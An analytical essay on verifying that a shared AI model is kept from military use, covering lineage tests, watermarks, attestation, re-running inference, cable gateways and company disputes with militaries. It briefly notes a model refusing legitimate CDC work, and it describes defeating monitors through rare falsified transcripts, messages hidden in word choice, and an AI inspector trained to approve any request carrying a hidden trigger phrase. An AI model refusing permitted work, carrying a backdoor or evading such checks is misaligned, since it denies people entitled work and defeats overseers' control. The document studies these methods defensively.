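Reuters reported that the researchers had used a version of Llama with 13 billion weights and only about 100,000 military dialogues. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, a word or part of a word. If each dialogue had 500 tokens and the researchers went through the set three times, the job took about 10¹⁹ operations, or roughly eight hours on one modern AI chip. The limit in Forethought's draft treaty is more than 80 million times higher. Training a model a hundred times larger on the same data would take about 800 chip-hours, or half a day on 64 chips.

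Fine-tuning takes little computing because most of the learning happened during the original training. It needs no large data centre or unusual purchase of chips, so inspectors who watch for big training runs would never notice it. Models that resist retraining might help, but Scher and Thiergart point out that most of the research on them assumes attackers with less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training, whereas a state might use more than 100 per cent if it could do so secretly.

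### Testing where a model came from

An inspector who obtains a suspect model may be able to tell whether it derives from the shared one. A lineage test looks for features that survive fine-tuning and other changes, such as storing the weights at lower precision. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) also counts storing weights this way as a means of deriving one model from another.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, describe one of the strongest tests so far. They give both models the same 200 inputs, which they keep secret so that a cheat can't prepare for them. A language model processes each input in layers, and every layer changes a long list of internal numbers, h. The researchers measure the size of each change relative to the numbers it started from:

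ρ = ‖h(after) − h(before)‖ / ‖h(before)‖

They also record how ρ differs from one layer to the next and how far the numbers have moved in total. If the two models' patterns are similar enough, the test labels them as related.

The researchers compared 14 source models with a pool of 56 models from seven families. The test correctly sorted all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. An older method called REEF labelled every unrelated pair as related. Tang and colleagues also tested six fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-weight Llama model, including ones for finance, mathematics and programming. All six scored as near-perfect matches with the original. A test like this would probably have identified ChatBIT.

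Finding no errors in 672 pairs is still compatible with a false-match rate of around 0.4 per cent, and perhaps more, because the pairs reuse the same models. That might be good enough to justify a closer inspection, but it is weak evidence for publicly accusing a government. The main comparison was also limited to models with up to 14 billion weights, which are much smaller than today's leading models.

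The larger obstacle is access to the suspect model. Tang and colleagues assume that the tester can read the model's internal numbers, so an army would have to let an inspector run tests on its own system. *Stemma* (2026) requires only that the tester can send the model questions and read its answers. That works when a company sells access to a suspicious model over the internet, but outsiders can't query an army's secret model. Even an army that agreed to testing could submit a legitimate model and hide the other one. A lineage test can therefore confirm a suspicion only about a model that someone has already found.

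### Training on the answers

Distillation is training one model, called the student, on another model's answers. The student may start from weights unrelated to the shared model, so it might not inherit the internal features that lineage tests are designed to detect.

According to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), existing ways of detecting distillation often rely on watermarks that the owner puts into the original model in advance. In a common scheme, a secret key marks some words as "green" at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose them. A student model trained on its answers picks up a fainter version of this bias. If half of all words are green and the student chooses green ones 52 per cent of the time across 10,000 test contexts, the probability of a result at least that high by chance is about 1 in 30,000. With only 1,000 contexts, the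 same percentage could easily be chance.

A stronger watermark is easier to detect but makes the answers worse. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) reduce this loss of quality by favouring the green words that a student is most likely to learn from. When they held the original model's accuracy on mathematics problems constant, their method lowered the chance of a false match from 9 to 1 per cent. The method worked even when they did not know the student's design.

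The mark may also fail to carry over from one subject to another. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports an experiment in which the owner marked a model's answers to mathematics questions. When a student model learned from 1,000 of the model's answers, none of them about mathematics, none of 100 test questions revealed the mark. When 50 of the 1,000 answers were about mathematics, 57 of the test questions revealed it. A shared project that marked only answers about weapons would therefore probably fail to detect a student trained only on the model's freight plans.

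A government could try to weaken the mark by having another model rewrite the answers before training a student model on them. Members would also have to decide who held the secret key, because anyone with the key could work out which words to change. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that needs the student's weights but not the original model's weights or training data. But as with the lineage tests, the inspector must first have the student.

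Preventing distillation looks more promising than tracing it afterwards. A project that hosts its own model can limit how many answers an account receives and look for the broad, repetitive questions that make good training data. But a ministry with a legitimate need for millions of answers would be hard to limit this way, and it could save those answers and pass them on.

### A substitute for the shared model

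An army may not need to steal the shared model or copy its answers, because it can legally download a good model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

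The lag is longer for some military purposes. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity only matches what closed models could do more than half a year earlier. Raschka notes that AI companies may also have reached these scores earlier with private models. An army relying on downloaded models could therefore be even further behind the leaders.

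A shared project could widen the gap between its models and openly published ones. Under MacAskill's plan, the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, and members would stop training leading models on their own. States outside the agreement could still publish their models. If the gap stayed at three or four months, a perfectly enforced civilian-use rule would delay an army's access to a given level of general ability by about that long.

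The substitute also makes cheating less tempting. In the made-up example from Coe and Vaynman's model, the other side had to detect at least a third of failed attempts. If downloadable models cut the cheat's gain from 50 to 20, the deal would hold without any detection. But it would be worth less to everyone, because the armies would have similar AI anyway.

Inspections are harder to interpret when armies can lawfully obtain other powerful models. Finding a powerful language model on an army's computers would not show that the army had used the shared model, because it could be a lawful download. Inspectors would need a lineage test to tell whether it came from the shared model. If the army had trained an open-weight model on the shared model's answers, the test would probably identify the open-weight model as the source, and the army could truthfully say that the weights came from there.

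### What each arrangement allows

**If the project hosts the model,** it could plausibly account for every copy of the weights within a few years, provided that the countries hosting its data centres can't copy them. To prevent copying, the project could cap outgoing data and have staff from several countries guard the buildings. MacAskill's plan would make copying harder to prevent, because it spreads the data centres across the founders' territory and so adds more governments that might copy the weights. Even if it hosts the model, the project could not plausibly account for every model trained on the answers, although limits on use would keep the problem smaller.

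**If a member hosts the model on hardware that the project controls,** full accounting depends on technology that has not yet been proven against a determined state. The member has the chips in its own building and unlimited time to tamper with them. Encrypting the weights or splitting the model could close much of this gap if the chips resist tampering and nobody can rebuild the part of the model that the host lacks. Until then, other members would know about the declared machines but would have to trust the host about any undeclared ones.

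**If members receive the weights,** accounting for every copy isn't plausible. Copying the weights takes minutes, fine-tuning them takes hours or days on a modest number of chips, and members already have everything they need to do both. Restricting nearly all of the world's AI chips might help, but would be much more ambitious than the shared project itself. Spies and whistleblowers could reveal a secret copy, but an honest member would have no practical way to prove that it had none.

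## Whether a state can prove its monitor is running without exposing secrets

A state may be able to prove that a monitor is running on its declared copies of the shared model, but it can't prove that it has no secret copies. Suppose a government hosts the model for its transport ministry in its own data centre, on hardware that the project controls. The other members want evidence that a classifier checks every request there. The government will provide it only if nobody abroad can read the ministry's bridge tables.

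### One request through a verified data centre

Harack and colleagues describe a procedure for rules about inference. Adapted to a civilian-use rule, it would handle the freight request like this:

1. Before the service starts, the government files an inference plan. The plan identifies the model by a fingerprint (a short code computed from its weights), lists the machines that will run it, and states which topics, users and amounts of computing it allows. It would also name the classifier.
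2. Inspectors compare the plan with the rule. The machines can stay locked until they receive a plan that the inspecting body has signed.
3. The ministry asks for a route for a sixty-tonne load. The classifier labels the exchange "permitted", and the model returns a route.
4. The data centre saves a transcript, which contains the request, the answer, the model's fingerprint, the classifier's label and details such as the time and the account.
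5. The data centre computes a hash of the transcript and sends the inspecting body only the hash. This is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a comma in the transcript. With a random number mixed in, it reveals nothing useful about the text.
6. Later, the inspecting body picks some of the hashes at random. The government must deliver the matching transcripts to a separate, sealed facility.
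7. Computers there recompute each hash, run the model and the classifier again, and compare the results with the transcript. They report whether everything matches, then erase the transcript.

If the government rewrote a transcript after sending its hash, the transcript would no longer match the hash. The second run would show whether a different model had written the answer, or whether the transcript recorded "permitted" where the classifier had output "not permitted".

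A perfect result proves that the declared classifier ran and gave the recorded label, but not that the label was right about the route's purpose. The crane company's request and the tank brigade's would both pass all seven steps.

Random checks are good at detecting routine falsification but are less likely to detect rare falsification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent of records are false, however many records there are. If a government falsified only 60 transcripts out of 10 million in a day, the same number of checks would have a 2 per cent chance of finding one. Inspectors would need to check about 540,000 transcripts, or 5 per cent of the total, for a 96 per cent chance.

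Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that lets a state keep its computing secret and still prove exactly what it did. They think states could come close with existing hardware. How close they could come depends on whether the evidence from the machines can be trusted.

### Signed statements from a chip

The quickest evidence is attestation. A chip that supports it contains a private key, which it uses to sign a hash of the software it has loaded. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature from abroad.

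*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a working proof of concept for parties that distrust each other. They first lock a shared list of what the machine will run. Each can then send the machine a fresh random number and receive a signed report tied to that number, so the operator can't reuse a report from before a change. They submit their own material only after this check. The prototype is not ready for a treaty because it accepts an identifier without verifying it cryptographically.

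Attestation proves that a chip with a certain key loaded certain software. Confidential computing also protects the code and data while the chip works on them, so even the owner of the building can't read them. Two states could review the code before it ran and still hide their data from each other.

Confidential computing may slow AI chips only slightly. According to Harack and colleagues, the chipmaker Nvidia advertises that its Blackwell chips can do confidential computing in large clusters almost as fast as ordinary computing. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that AI chips do not yet support confidential computing for work spread over several chips. It describes the method as better suited to jobs that fit on one chip, whereas a model that fills a terabyte has to be spread over many.

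Ansari judged in September 2026 that attested inference was roughly two to three years away, mainly because suppliers had not built existing technology into their products. None of the four large suppliers in the study offered attested inference through an API. A certificate tying each answer to the request, the model and the state of the hardware would suit a treaty better, but Ansari estimated that this was five to ten years away.

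Attestation is hardest to rely on when the host state is hostile, because the host can take chips apart and attestation is worthless if someone extracts the key. Nvidia did not design confidential computing on its earlier Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Inspectors would also struggle to find a backdoor built into a chip. Harack and colleagues explain that an advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, that the known ways of mapping them destroy the chip, and that no test can prove that another chip is identical to the one mapped. Simpler, older chips are easier to inspect but slower. In a wide project, some members would also have to accept keys vouched for by American companies such as AMD, whose chips the two-way prototype uses.

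The inspecting body could send every chip a challenge every few seconds, leaving little time to remove and alter one. But AI chips often break down, so a missing reply would be weak evidence of tampering.

Another defence is to put the chip in a box that shows when somebody has opened it, as in the FlexHEG design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that the enclosure can be simpler if states want only verification, because it then has to ensure only that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. If the device must also enforce a rule, it has to disable the chip before an attacker can extract the keys or get round the controls.

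"A large number" makes sense as a standard for a treaty that limits giant training runs, but a military that wants help planning fuel and routes might need only a few dozen altered chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists confidential tests of AI models among the device's possible uses, but says engineers must still solve several technical problems before it is secure. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* still listed tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions.

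### Running the model again

Re-running a request in the sealed facility doesn't require trusting the host's chips, but checking the answer is difficult because language models seldom give exactly the same answer twice. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly at random. The rest comes from rounding. Chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on their workload, and different orders give slightly different totals. In one experiment, a model gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 runs, even with the deliberate randomness switched off.

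An honest host could therefore fail the check, and a dishonest one could blame rounding. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with this by having the host and the verifier use the same random seed, the starting number from which software generates its random choices. That leaves only the rounding. For each token, the verifier works out which one it would have picked and computes

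δ = score of the verifier's token − score of the host's token

A token's score is the model's preference for it plus the shared random number. δ is zero when both sides pick the same token, which they did for more than 98 per cent of tokens. Rounding occasionally produces a small δ, while a different model or different settings produce larger values more often. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold it set using runs on trusted machines.

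The method detected almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, when a host had secretly substituted a compressed version of the model. A variant that compares the model's internal numbers needed only two tokens, but it doesn't check how the host chose the words, so a dishonest host could write any text and then compute internal numbers to match.

Checking an answer also takes less computing than writing it. A model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once, which is typically three to ten times faster, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). Checking 5 per cent of a day's transcripts would therefore add less than 2 per cent to the computing. This improves on the slow methods that Harack and colleagues reviewed in July 2025.

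Rinberg and colleagues tested models with 3 to 30 billion weights, much smaller than today's leading ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that the subtlest change they tried was harder to detect in the larger of two models when honest hosts used different kinds of chip. The verifier also needs the exact model. That is easy for the shared model, but if the ministry had fine-tuned its own version, the government would have to give the sealed facility those weights too.

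AI agents are harder to check than chatbots. If the ministry's agent looks up road closures online, for example, the facility needs a transcript that includes every page the agent read to repeat the agent's work. Data could also leave the building through the internet connection. Harack and colleagues say their scheme cannot by itself verify work that uses outside tools such as the internet.

Zero-knowledge proofs would in theory let the ministry keep its transcripts private. The host would prove mathematically that the declared model had produced a particular answer to a hidden request, and nobody would have to trust the chips.

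Proofs of this kind take too much computation to be practical for now. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 15 days. In September 2026, Ansari still judged the overhead for leading models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use, and estimated that the technique needs roughly five to ten years of research. A state could prove the output of a linear probe with far less computation, but the proof would be of little use unless the state also proved that the numbers fed into the probe came from the model, which would require most of the computation it had saved.

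### Watching the cables

Re-running a request can show that its transcript is genuine, but not that the host has handed over a hash for every request. The host might answer an army brigade's requests on the same machines and keep no record. To detect this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes a gateway device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, which hashes all the traffic that passes through it. If the host sent the brigade an undeclared answer, the inspecting body would hold a hash that matched no declared transcript.

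The two states need not trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, so each side can watch what the other's equipment sends. The host can confirm that the inspecting body receives only hashes. When the device needs a random number, each side commits to one of its own before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result. The device also releases data on a fixed schedule, because the host could otherwise send a coded message by varying the gaps between packets.

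A host could still hide a message inside a permitted answer by choosing between words that the model ranks almost equally, because the verifier has to tolerate small rounding differences. Rinberg and colleagues found that, for one model, their check reduced the information that could be hidden this way to less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum, which would slow the theft of the model's weights at least 200-fold.

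*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* converts this result to about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

A ministry's service would be much smaller. If it gave 10 million answers a day of 500 tokens each, the leak would be about 60 megabytes a day, and stealing the same model would take more than 40 years. But that leak could still carry a great deal of military work, which matters more for a civilian-use rule than theft of the weights. Sixty megabytes can hold around 10 million words, and a brigade's supply plan might need a few thousand.

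Engineers could close most of this channel by making the model's calculations exactly repeatable, so the verifier would not have to tolerate any differences. The gateway paper cites software released in 2026 that is meant to do this for a large commercial model with little loss of speed.

The gateway was still a design when the paper appeared in June 2026. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. The designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would also need strict physical security around the building, since the method fails if the machines have any other link to the outside, such as a hidden radio.

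### Six layers of evidence

Because each technical method can fail, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. Any one layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip did | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
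| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total computing, to compare with the declared total | Technical problems remain, and checks probably need a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
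| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the host's help | Other states may be unable to check it |

Adding layers helps more when they fail independently. Suppose a cheat has an even chance of getting past each of six layers. If the layers are independent, the cheat gets past all six about once in 64 attempts. If the three technical layers fail together, and so do the three that rely on people, there are in effect only two layers, and the cheat succeeds one time in four.

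Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some share weaknesses. The taps and the sensors would both send their data to trusted computers for analysis, so a flaw in those computers could undermine both. A small, loyal unit might defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Members could reduce the overlap by having different countries build the computers that analyse each kind of data.

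The layers also provide different kinds of information. A power meter might reveal undeclared computing, but it cannot distinguish a civilian freight plan from a military one. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces separating permitted computations from prohibited ones. Inspectors need transcripts to learn what was requested, and they will often need a person to tell them what it was for.

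Three of the layers still need much technical work. The first requires a way to compare a scanned chip with its published design, and manufacturers would then have to adopt well-tested security features in their leading chips. The second requires a way to prove from the data sent between chips that a cluster did only the declared work, and nobody has a tested method yet. The third requires accurate predictions of how much power a given job should use, and tests that catch fake code or data. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get round all three until this research makes substantial progress. The other layers need no new technology, so a project could start with them.

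### Keeping the records secret

States may refuse inspections that would also help a rival in a war, as Coe and Vaynman argue. The sealed facility therefore has to reveal as little as possible, ideally a single bit for each judgment (compliant or not).

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) tests a less strict arrangement between an AI provider and a user. The prototype runs the AI service in a sealed environment and requires the service to declare a report in a signed log before sending it to the provider. In the test, the user and the provider retrieved the same report and the same reasons for disclosing it. The report did not repeat the secret, but the AI model had written the "[REDACTED]" markers, so the redaction depended on the model's discretion. An inspector that could send only one of two fixed verdicts would not have this dependence.

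Even a one-bit verdict could leak information if a rival controlled the test. The rival could program it to return "not compliant" whenever a transcript mentioned a particular bridge, and could learn many such details over a thousand verdicts. Harack and colleagues propose that both states review the code before it runs, and that each state be allowed to test any part the other keeps hidden. This scrutiny protects the inspected state but also helps it evade the classifier, so the states would have to negotiate how much of the test stays secret.

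The host could also hand over hashes immediately but reveal the transcripts months or years later, when their contents were less sensitive. This might protect next week's convoy timetable, which is soon out of date, but it would do little for the load limits of bridges, which may not change for decades. The longer the delay, the longer a violation could continue before anyone found it.

If the inspected state hosts the sealed facility, the others may suspect tampering, and if a rival hosts it, the inspected state may fear theft. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre in a country not closely aligned with either side. Both sides would verify the hardware and monitor the building, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe the computers' memory unilaterally if it feared a physical attack. Having several such centres in different countries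 would make it harder for one host to extract concessions by threatening to shut its own.

Construction could start now, but some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solutions. Cutting the building off from all networks would reduce the risk of hacking, but the two states need information from inside to know that nobody has interfered. A shared project's own data centres would not automatically count as neutral, because the members hosting them would also be under inspection.

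Some cases will need human judgment. Harack and colleagues describe options ranging from fully automatic checks to assessors with wide freedom to explore the records. In a middle option, a computer would handle routine cases and refer disputed ones to a person, who would see only material the inspected state had agreed to release. The assessor could deliver the verdict by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside the building.

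Human inspection of sensitive material has some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. People are also well suited to reviewing an inference plan, which is short enough to read and debate. Only an AI inspector could practically review millions of transcripts, and both states would have to trust it.

### Who checks the monitor

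Reviewing an AI inspector's code shows how it runs but reveals much less about how it will behave, which depends on its weights. A member that helped train the inspector might have taught it to approve any request containing a certain harmless-looking phrase, and nobody could reliably find this by reading billions of weights. Reviewing the training data would not rule this out, since Anthropic showed in October 2026 that such data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

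Confidential computing could prove that both states were running exactly the inspector they had approved, but it would not reveal a hidden loyalty that both had missed. A sealed facility that let out only verdicts would limit what a disloyal inspector could leak, though the inspector could still give false verdicts.

The cryptography may need replacing during the life of a treaty. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to their findings about cryptographic weaknesses and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Attestation depends on digital signatures, and commitments depend on hashes. A host that could forge the signatures could fake a report from its chips. A host that could find two transcripts with the same hash could commit to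 one and later reveal the other. A treaty would need a way to replace both methods quickly, including on chips already installed in members' data centres.

The gateway design suggests a way to do without a jointly trusted inspector. Each state could bring its own AI model as an inspector, and both inspectors could read the same transcripts inside the sealed facility. If both approved a transcript, each state would have a verdict from a system it had built itself and would not have to trust the other's. But a state could train its inspector to approve everything its own ministries did, or to reject everything a rival's did. When the inspectors disagreed, a human assessor would have to read the transcript, and the ministry would again have to trust a person with its bridge tables.

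## What happened when AI suppliers set limits on military customers

No government has yet had to let a shared project's inspectors read its requests to a model, so the closest test comes from companies that sell AI to armed forces. Some of these companies forbid certain uses and then have to find out whether the customer complies, as Microsoft had to do with the Israeli military in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both negotiated with the US Defense Department over limits, but only OpenAI reached an agreement.

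The companies' limits were much narrower than a civilian-use rule. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US forces also relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude model for targeting in Iran, where it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). These uses would break almost any civilian-use rule, but Anthropic's policy forbade only lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

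A company also has less power over its customer than a group of states would. An army can switch to a competitor, and the company's own government can bind the company by law. But secrecy is easier for a company to handle. An American supplier can send American engineers with security clearances to work beside American officers, whereas a shared project would have to ask a government to admit foreigners.

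### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft sold Israel's defence ministry software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. In May 2025, after protests by some of its staff, Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

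That August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's signals-intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's European data centres. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in both Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Microsoft bans customers from using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so it hired outside lawyers to investigate.

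The recordings were on Microsoft's own machines, but the company did not open them because it had promised its customers privacy. The investigators worked from business records such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged that the journalists had sources with information the company could not access under its privacy commitments.

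In late September, seven weeks after the report, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including storage and AI services that one unit used. It kept its other contracts with the ministry, including work on cybersecurity. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre, within days of the report, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud.

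Microsoft ran the service but knew less about its use than a few reporters did, because it had agreed not to look at the customer's data. It could still see how much data the customer stored. An intelligence unit that stores thousands of terabytes is probably not keeping routine records such as payroll, so a large storage bill can be a reason to ask questions. Military use of a language model is much harder to spot this way, because generating a brigade's supply plan would not noticeably change a ministry's bill.

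### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. When the two discussed a wider deployment in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not address the mass surveillance AI had made possible.

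In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree and threatened to label it a supply-chain risk if it refused. That designation is meant for suppliers whose products might endanger national-security systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, under which the government would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

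Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal label followed on 3 March. Hegseth based it on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

### Whether Anthropic could see or stop anything

The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. A government lawyer repeated the warning in court in March, saying that Anthropic might "manipulate the software" instead of just raising concerns.

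Anthropic gave evidence that it could do none of this. Once a contractor or the Pentagon has installed a model, the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what users type. An installed model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before anybody uses it.

Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. By the time she ruled in August, the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

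Anthropic has caught weapons developers on its commercial service, but it could not have caught an American officer doing something forbidden with Claude Gov.

The government's remaining argument was about the next model. At a hearing in July, its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the appeals court thought in May that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or its successor, because AI would be totally different three months later.

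Lin answered that any supplier's model carries the same risk, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would act on it. That is a good answer to the accusation against the company, but the technical worry remains. A member state that had to run a monitor trained by its rivals would have more reason for the same worry.

A question Anthropic asked about a military operation was also used as evidence against it. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put into the court record described the company raising concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about Claude's part in the operation. Anthropic had no way to see the prompts, so it cannot have learned of Claude's role from them. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether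 Anthropic would make its software stop working. Before the label, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

### Two courts and two laws

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and on 27 August struck down the label under the first law. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Anthropic had never disputed this, and it accepted in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

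Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under the second law. In April the court refused to suspend the label, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute.

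The courts reached different results partly because the laws define the risk differently. The first law covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The majority in Washington read the second law as covering anyone who manipulates a product to deny a function, so what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "deny" to mean simply declining to grant or allow something.

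The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it had no kill switch, saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for covert and hostile acts, not for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

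Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the label remains in effect under the second law.

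The Pentagon moved to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Michael said in June that the move was about two thirds complete, and MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon was installing OpenAI's and Google's models across its classified networks. In September, the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On that schedule, replacing a supplier whose model it had used in a war would take about seven months.

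The Pentagon's side has a reasonable argument that doesn't depend on politics. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement by the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that commanders can't be sure what they can count on if a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will work when called on.

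AI models sometimes refuse legitimate official work. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency. Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious. But a refusal that only delays a health official could get people killed in a battle.

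### OpenAI's monitored service

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

Besides relying on the contract, OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud, keeps control of what it calls the safety stack, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers working with the government. It does not install models on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field such as those inside a drone. The company says this lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating its own classifiers.

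Of the three companies' arrangements, OpenAI's is therefore the most like project hosting. If it works as described, an outside body is already checking how the world's most powerful military uses a general-purpose model on a classified network, and the military has agreed to this.

The contract is harder to check than the red lines suggest. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could in principle change what the rule forbids. OpenAI says the contract refers to the weapons and surveillance rules as they exist today, and that later changes will not loosen it. But the wording OpenAI has published gives a version date for only one Pentagon directive, and none for its other references to department policy.

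A classifier would also have to detect things that happen outside the text. Suppose an analyst asks the model to rank fifty vehicles by how likely they are to be carrying fighters. The request looks the same whether an officer will study the list for an hour or a computer will send the first entry straight to a drone. A drone with a working data link could act on an answer from a data centre. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, but that applies to drones that have to work with their radios jammed.

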